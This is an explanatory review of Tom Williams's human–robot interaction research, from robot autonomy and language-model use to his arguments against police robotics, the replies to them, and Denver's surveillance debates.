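Williams's group then moved from online simulations to a laboratory game. A small robot called Misty II collected coloured resources in another room, and the player spent them to clear a board. Every 50 seconds the robot reconsidered what to collect, and either announced a change or asked about it. The researchers added communication delays to imitate work in space. Sousa Silva, Lieng and colleagues analysed data from 60 people from an engineering university in *Worth the Wait* (2023). Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues later analysed data from 76 people from Mines, using the same three message styles, in *Evaluating Robotic Performative Autonomy in Collaborative Contexts Impacted by Latency*.

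| Robot's message | Time to finish (60 people) | Rating as teammate, out of 5 (60 people) | Awareness, out of 1 (76 people) | Workload, out of 100 (76 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked player to choose | 547 seconds | 4.0 | 0.88 | 46 |
| Asked for yes or no | 506 seconds | 3.7 | 0.89 | 45 |
| Announced its decision | 434 seconds | 3.2 | 0.87 | 41 |

In the 2023 study, questions slowed the game because the robot stood idle while it waited for an answer, and longer delays slowed the game further. Players still considered the robot that asked questions to be a better teammate, and their workload did not change measurably. The study did not measure situation awareness.

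The later study did, and found no benefit. Awareness was high whatever the robot said, and workload was higher when it asked questions. Sousa Silva and colleagues suggested that frequent messages and a screen showing all the important information left little room for awareness to improve. They also thought that the 2023 study might have missed an increase in workload because it had not weighted the parts of the NASA questionnaire, which both studies used.

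*Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same 76 players saw the robot as more autonomous when it announced its decision than when it asked them to choose. On a new 15-item scale, they rated its autonomy an average of 4.9 out of 7 when it announced its decision and 4.1 when it asked. Players did not trust the robot less or consider it less intelligent when it seemed dependent, though the researchers had expected both. Long communication delays did lower ratings of trust and intelligence.

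Together, the tests support a narrower use of performative autonomy than the first experiment suggested. A question is most likely to help when the person is overloaded and would otherwise miss something, and a robot that asks all the time may add work. In Williams, *Adaptive Model of Robot Performative Autonomy*, a project description for students, the robot therefore predicts how aware its teammate is, then asks questions if predicted awareness is low and carries on alone if it is high.

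Bezerra, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Collabor-Action!*. They used data from an experiment with 120 people to train three reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error what actions give the best results. A second experiment, also with 120 people, compared the best algorithm with a simple hand-written rule. They hypothesised that adapting the robot's questions would improve awareness most when workload was high.

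### Choosing words from a small memory

Once a robot has decided to speak, it has to describe things in words its listener will understand. The small working memory in Williams's NSF-funded project helps it choose those words. If a visitor has just mentioned "the room with the green door", the robot can start with the green door, even though it may also have stored the room's number, floor, size and neighbours.

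The shortcut can fail, for example when there is a second green door nearby and the robot has to retrieve another property from long-term memory. The size of the working memory also matters. A very small one may lose the green door before the robot needs it, and a large one takes a long time to search.

### Language models as Scarecrows

Large language models can produce fluent descriptions without any of this machinery. Williams was hostile to them at first. *The Confucian Matador*, which he wrote in 2020 with Zhu and two other colleagues, called language modelling "fabrication by imitation" and described it as especially unsuitable for robots.

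Three years later, Williams accepted a limited use of language models. *Scarecrows in Oz* (Williams, Matuszek and colleagues, 2023) compares them with Wizard of Oz, a common research method in which a hidden person performs some function that the robot lacks. A researcher who studies robots' gestures, for example, might have an assistant type out what participants say instead of building a speech recogniser. A language model can also stand in for a missing function. The paper calls a model used this way a Scarecrow, after the character in *The Wizard of Oz* who has no brain.

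Their main example was DIARC. Before students can study how it handles emotion or moral reasoning, they have to write rules in a difficult grammatical formalism that turn English sentences into logical formulae. A short prompt to ChatGPT produced the right formulae for some sample sentences. Students can then work on what matters to their project, and somebody can replace the model later.

The term covers only temporary substitutes. Williams and colleagues would count a language model as a proper engineering solution if it were the best available parser and met all the researcher's needs. They objected more strongly to connecting a model directly to a robot's voice. The models of 2023 often made false statements with confidence, and could produce racist or sexist language. Williams and colleagues argued that such speech would be more dangerous coming from a robot, because people treat robots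 as social and moral agents. They also feared that robots would speak in a white male voice by default, because that voice dominates the models' training text.

These risks depend on where the model is used in the architecture. A model that only translates an instruction into a formula has little chance of producing insulting speech, though it may still get the formula wrong. One that decides how to answer an immoral request can bypass the moral check that Jackson and Williams added to DIARC. Both uses create problems for research, because companies keep many details of their models secret and a new version may behave differently from the one in a published experiment.

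*Scarecrows in Oz* is a position paper, and it contains no experiment on whether people are better or worse off with a Scarecrow. Its practical proposal is that researchers should report four things:

- the exact model, version and prompts they used;
- why they used a language model instead of another method;
- the ethical risks and what they did about them;
- whether the model is a temporary substitute or a permanent part, and what replacing or validating it would take.

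More accurate models would resolve some of the objections from 2023, but other researchers would still need most of this information to repeat an experiment.

*Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction* (Matuszek, Williams and colleagues, 2026) extended the proposal to people outside research. The guidelines came out of a 2024 workshop with more than 30 attendees and identify five groups: researchers, engineers, end users, the people who decide to acquire a robot, and lawyers and regulators. Researchers need enough technical detail to repeat the work, and engineers need to know how the model is likely to fail. A nurse who works with a medication delivery robot may have had no say in acquiring it, and needs a plain explanation of how the language model affects its behaviour. The hospital administrator who chose it needs similar information before buying, perhaps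 in a specification sheet. None of the papers that Matuszek and colleagues reviewed mentioned where the models' training data came from. The guidelines do not cover bystanders, such as museum visitors near a talking robot, although Matuszek and colleagues recognise that these people may have privacy concerns.

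## Robotics and social justice: his arguments and the replies

In 2016, while a doctoral student at Tufts, Williams attended an open day at DFKI, the German research centre for AI, in Bremen. One exhibit, a robot called AILA designed for space exploration, had a woman's face and figure. Williams asked the technician why the robot had a chest, and the technician said it made room for more computer chips. Williams told the podcast AI for All Tomorrows in June 2025 that the episode helped lead him to the questions in his book. An early reviewer of the book thought it unfair to rely on a technician's answer, so Williams wrote to a lead designer. He recalls the designer replying that the female form was a cheap hack to attract attention.

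The lab began studying gender through its work on how politely a robot should refuse a command. A speaker's gender affects what listeners consider polite, and people readily think of robots as male or female. In *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) therefore examined how people judged male and female robots that rejected commands from men and women. The results suggested that people may view a refusal more favourably when the robot is male, and when the person refused is a man. People may also prefer robots whose gender matches their own or that of the person giving the command.

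A company that wanted people to accept its robots' refusals could take the first result as a reason to make the robots male. People might then like the robots more, but the design would also reinforce the idea that men are entitled to say no.

### The 2020 open letter

Williams turned his attention to policing during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. He saw armoured police vehicles in the street from his balcony in Denver, and police were using tear gas a few blocks away. He and Kerstin Haring, a roboticist now at the University of Denver, led a campaign called #NoJusticeNoRobots, which asked roboticists to refuse to work with the police. Its open letter, *No Justice, No Robots*, lists about 110 signatories, with Williams first and Haring second. About half were doctoral students.

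The signatories pledged not to help carry out or publish robotics or AI research done with state and local police, or with national agencies such as the immigration and border services. They would not accept money to develop technology for these agencies. Those at universities would petition their employers to cut ties with agencies that had shown brutality, prejudice or white supremacist tendencies.

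The letter acknowledged that some police departments had not shown brutality, and that some researchers did valuable work with them. It said legislation was probably the strongest protection against misuse, and called on governments to get the public's informed consent before buying robots. If nobody could stop the police from acquiring robots, it asked for proper training and community-oriented policing. Williams and Haring later took stricter positions on most of these points.

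### The argument for refusing all police work

In *No Justice, No Robots*, a paper with the same main title as the letter, Williams and Haring (2023) argue that no collaboration between roboticists and American police is justified. Their first premise is that a rational collaboration requires well-grounded trust. Following the philosopher David Danks, they define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to others, and count it as well grounded if one has good reason to believe that those others are disposed to act well. The premise therefore puts the burden of proof on the police, since a roboticist who lacks such reasons should not collaborate, even without proof that the police are disposed to act badly.

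Roboticists make themselves vulnerable in three ways, the most familiar of which is misuse of their technology. In 2018, police in Bangor, Maine, used a robot carrying explosives to bomb the home of a mentally ill resident.

Collaboration can also make a bad partner look legitimate, regardless of what the technology does. Williams and Haring compare police partnerships to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, who used the connection to improve his reputation. They argue that a university that publicises its work on police technology implies that the police are a good answer to social problems and deserve public money.

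The third risk is that students from communities the police have oppressed may avoid a laboratory or department that works with the police. White and Asian men already dominate robotics. If fewer people from other groups join, the field will have fewer people who might recognise that a design would harm their communities.

The second premise is that American policing does not warrant this trust. Williams and Haring argue that a roboticist has to trust the individual officer, the officer's department, and policing as an institution. They imagine Rita, who has built a delivery robot for hospitals. Somebody could use it to push patients down the stairs, but Rita has no reason to suspect that hospital staff want to, or that hospitals exist for that purpose. She might still have to refuse to work with a hospital if it were of a type that had historically enabled discrimination against LGBT patients,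 because her work could improve its reputation.

Williams and Haring begin their case against policing as an institution with its origins. Police forces in the north-eastern United States controlled immigrant workers, the Texas Rangers violently suppressed Native and Mexican residents, and Southern police grew out of slave patrols. They argue that the institution's basic purpose has not changed. Drawing on the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, they describe how the federal government tied grants to the number of drug arrests, and how police could add to their budgets by seizing property. Black Americans then faced worse treatment throughout the justice system and, after a conviction, legal barriers to work, housing and voting.

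Williams and Haring also doubt that reform would help. Community policing, in their view, takes money from services that prevent crime and brings police into more of people's lives. When New York reduced the penalty for possessing marijuana, police continued to target minorities through stop-and-frisk searches and court summonses. They also consider accountability weak, citing figures from the campaign group Campaign Zero showing that only 5 per cent of civilian complaints against the Los Angeles police succeeded, and none of those alleging discrimination.

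Williams and Haring conclude from these premises that roboticists should refuse every police collaboration, including work on bomb-disposal robots and on robots that interview child witnesses. They accept that such projects may pose no direct risk, but argue that the projects would still legitimise the police, help to increase their budgets and extend their role. They want researchers to campaign for police abolition and to pursue socially useful projects with social workers, mental health professionals and emergency responders outside the police. They call this programme abolitionist robotics.

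### Does the argument cover every project?

The risk of misuse varies by project. A robot that recognises faces is easy to use against protesters, unlike one that asks a child neutral questions. Bomb-disposal robots fall in between. In Dallas in 2016, police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a sniper. Williams and Haring count this as misuse, but the gunman had killed five officers, and the robot spared others from approaching him.

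For the safest projects, the argument therefore depends on whether partnerships make the police seem more legitimate and deter students from joining academic departments that have them. The paper offers little evidence of how large either effect is, and it measures neither. A widely advertised partnership with a big-city force would presumably improve the force's reputation more than a better sensor display for a bomb squad would.

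Williams and Haring also treat trust as a threshold. If an institution falls below it, no project's benefits can justify working with that institution, so nobody has to weigh the lives a bomb-disposal robot might save against the respectability it might lend the institution. They propose doing the work with other institutions instead. But where the police run the only bomb squad, a boycott could leave its technicians with worse equipment for years before a replacement for the squad exists.

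The argument is much stronger for someone who already accepts that policing's basic mission is unjustifiable, because they would see anything that strengthens the institution as harmful. Someone who considers policing a badly flawed but necessary service could accept most of the history and still favour some projects, with safeguards. The disagreement is mainly about abolition, which the theory of trust does little to settle.

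A police department would also struggle to earn an exception. Poor figures count against it, and Williams and Haring suggest that missing figures can too. They have a reason for this: the police are often the only source of data about their own conduct, and Baltimore's department once reported making no stops in an entire year. For colleagues who remain unconvinced, they propose four questions that reviewers should ask about a police project:

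- What are the agency's origins, and how do they affect the case for working with it?
- Is there evidence of violence or racism in the department over the past ten years?
- Does the team include people qualified to judge that evidence, especially Black, Latino and Indigenous scholars and experts on systemic racism?
- Have the communities where the technology would be used approved it and helped to design it?

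A department with a clean recent record and local support could do well on most of these questions, but the paper's general rule would still exclude it.

Legal scholars have proposed regulating police robots instead of boycotting them. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari (2023) describe robots that answer emergency calls, look for missing people and reach barricaded suspects. They expect robots to improve policing in some ways, but warn that mobile machines with cameras and analytical software will spread surveillance. The safety argument is strongest for barricaded suspects, since a robot can go in first and give officers time to avoid a shooting. Williams and Haring, however, cite the concern that police may use more violence when they face less danger. They also support legal limits, but argue that regulators act slowly and that researchers can refuse immediately.

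Robot manufacturers took a narrower position, objecting to weapons. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) announced an open letter signed with Boston Dynamics, Unitree and other companies. Police could use an unarmed robot dog to watch a crowd without violating the letter's principle, but researchers who signed the 2020 pledge could not help develop the dog for that purpose.

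The effect of a boycott also depends on whether the police need the people who join it. Williams and Haring argue that they do, because most robots are specialised and nobody would build one that wields a taser without intending to. They make an exception for cheap, general-purpose drones. Surplus military robots may be another exception, since by their own figures police had acquired 700 robots by 2016 through a Pentagon programme that gives away surplus equipment. A roboticist who works for the military and refuses to work for the police may still end up supplying them.

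### Military funding and Robots for Social Justice

The US Air Force, Navy and Army have funded Williams's research, and the 2020 pledges do not mention the armed forces. In the 2023 paper, he and Haring describe collaboration with national defence organisations as morally fraught but "less clear-cut" than working with police. They hope roboticists will apply the same framework to military work, and cite an essay in which Benjamin Kuipers, who worked with Williams on the Vulcan wheelchair, explains why he does not take military money. They do not work out what the framework would imply for the military, but its test of an institution's origins, incentives and conduct would apply there too, as would the concern about lending legitimacy.

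Williams has also worked on how researchers should choose projects. In *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI*, Williams and Wen (2021) borrowed a framework that helps engineering students decide which projects address real human needs. They compared it with the previous year's research on AI for human-robot interaction and used a speculative exercise to imagine where the field might go.

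In *Robots for Social Justice (R4SJ)*, Zhu, Wen and Williams (2024) extended the analysis to ten years of papers from the main HRI conference. They were concerned that work presented as progress might benefit other researchers and engineers more than society. Their recommendations centre on human capabilities, or what people are able to do and to be. They recommended that researchers listen closely to a community to show that it values the capability a robot is supposed to improve. They also asked researchers to explain the structural conditions behind the community's priorities, and to map who has power within the community, who has power over it, and how power is divided between it and the engineers.

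Under these recommendations, a team that wants to build a robot companion for a nursing home would have to find out whether residents want company from a robot, and whether they are lonely because the home employs too few people. The team would also have to consider who gains if managers buy the robot instead of hiring staff. The answers might lead it to build something else or nothing.

Zhu and colleagues state that an Air Force Young Investigator award and an NSF CAREER award funded part of this work. If a funder counts as a stakeholder, the map of power they recommend should include the Air Force.

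### Degrees of Freedom

MIT Press published Williams's book *Degrees of Freedom: On Robotics and Social Justice* in December 2025. Williams told readers of his newsletter, in *Update 12*, that the free digital edition came out five weeks late because of a problem at the publisher. The book uses the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's "matrix of domination", which divides power into four domains. Interpersonal power works through everyday interaction, cultural power through norms and stereotypes, disciplinary power through rules and surveillance, and structural power through laws and institutions. Williams argues that roboticists, including those in his own lab, have mostly studied interpersonal power, such as whether a robot can persuade someone to do something.

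The chapters on cultural power cover what robots look like and how they speak. Williams traces the popular idea of a robot to *The Steam Man of the Prairies*, an American story of the 1860s with a mechanical man depicted as Black. Later fiction and theatre made robots look white but kept them in servants' and labourers' jobs. The engineer Joseph Engelberger, an admirer of Isaac Asimov's stories, helped bring robots into factories. In *Degrees of Freedom Update 7*, Williams quotes Engelberger as saying that since people could no longer "have slaves or kick around black people", the robot served that purpose.

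Williams and a historian put this history into a separate paper for robotics students. One reviewer called it unfair because Engelberger had never said anything racist to him in the 1980s, but that recollection does not refute a documented quotation. A stronger objection is that one man's motives cannot show why today's engineers design robots as they do. Williams's evidence about the present includes AILA and studies finding that humanoid robots tend to look white and to match the gender people associate with the robots' jobs. He also limits the claim geographically, noting that Japanese engineers reacted to the same early play about robot workers by building a robot for social interaction instead of labour.

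Williams does not think there is a simple alternative. Making more robots look like people of colour would put those robots in servants' roles. Removing signs of identity may not work either, because people infer race and gender from a voice or a job. His lab showed trans and non-binary people a robot that used they/them pronouns. The participants were enthusiastic, but worried that companies would exploit the idea for publicity. They also feared that if all robots used these pronouns, people might meet more non-binary robots than non-binary humans, which could dehumanise non-binary people.

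The two chapters on disciplinary power deal with robots' moral reasoning and perception. In *Degrees of Freedom Update 3* (2025), Williams says that society is debating how to use language models and face recognition safely, but that people overlook some subtler effects, such as how these systems can reinforce particular ideas about what race and gender are. If so, a more accurate face recognition system could still do harm by sorting people into fixed categories or making surveillance more effective.

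He also argues that algorithms meant to control robots' behavior can end up controlling people, often by white and male standards. This applies to his own lab's work on refusals. When a robot rebukes someone for breaking a norm, that norm may be a custom its designers wrongly assume everyone shares.

The chapter on structural power covers the history of American policing, how police use robots, how roboticists help to legitimise the police, and the case for abolitionist robotics. Like the other main chapters, it ends with a range of responses, which Williams labels "revising", "rethinking" and "ripping up" in *Degrees of Freedom Update 9*. Revising means keeping the current approach but avoiding its worst results, rethinking means questioning its assumptions, and ripping up means starting again from a different history.

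Ericka Johnson, a professor of gender and society at Linköping University, is one of several scholars who praise the book on the publisher's page. She commends it for suggesting how to build better robots as well as criticising existing ones. But when Williams spoke in the Netherlands, scientists told him that race was an American problem, a claim he considers historically false. He estimates that three quarters of the students in his robot ethics class love it. The rest dislike either the amount of reading and writing or what they regard as "woke" content.

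### Drones and plate readers in Denver

In February 2026, Williams made his case against police robots in an opinion article for The Colorado Sun. Denver's city council had voted against continuing to use Flock cameras, which automatically record passing number plates. Mayor Mike Johnston overrode the vote, and hundreds of residents complained at public meetings. Williams asked why there was so little anger about the city's drones. Denver had signed contracts with Flock and Skydio the previous autumn, and police had since flown Skydio drones over the city hundreds of times.

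His main example was Chula Vista, California, where police made 20,000 drone flights in six years, mostly over Latino and working-class neighbourhoods. Residents said the noise made them feel that their homes were no longer their own, and at least one went to hospital because of the stress. Williams predicted that police would combine drone video with licence plate readings in software such as that made by Palantir, a Denver data analysis company. Predictive systems would then choose people for drones to follow, and the new recordings would feed the next predictions.

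Most of this evidence comes from other cities, and the combined system is a forecast, not a description of what Denver's police were doing. The Chula Vista figures are also hard to interpret without knowing where emergency calls came from. If the drones mainly answered calls, they would fly most often over the neighbourhoods that made the most calls. The noise and recording would still be just as intrusive for people living below.

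Police value drones because a drone can reach an emergency before officers do and show them what to expect. Williams replied that police violence is not correlated with the danger officers face, so reducing the danger may not reduce the violence. He added that acting at a distance can make violence easier, and that an officer working through a drone can only move it or use whatever it carries. This last point is weaker for an unarmed drone that flies ahead of officers, because the officers can still talk to people when they arrive.

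Plate readers have a more straightforward benefit, since they help police recover stolen vehicles. But they can also send armed officers to the wrong car. In 2020, police in neighbouring Aurora held a group of Black girls at gunpoint after a reader matched their minivan's plate to that of a motorcycle stolen in Montana. Requiring officers to check the plate's state and the type of vehicle before a stop could prevent that mistake, but it would not limit the records the cameras keep of everyone else's movements, which concern privacy campaigners more. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the only way to protect people is to have no such networks.

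By July 2026, Denver was giving up its Flock cameras. The council had opposed them before Williams wrote, and he objected mainly to the drones, so the decision is not evidence that his article changed the city's policy. The change may not reduce surveillance much either. Schneier (2026), in *July 2026 Archives*, doubted that cities would gain by switching to Axon, a rival supplier whose cameras also collect personal details beyond plate numbers.
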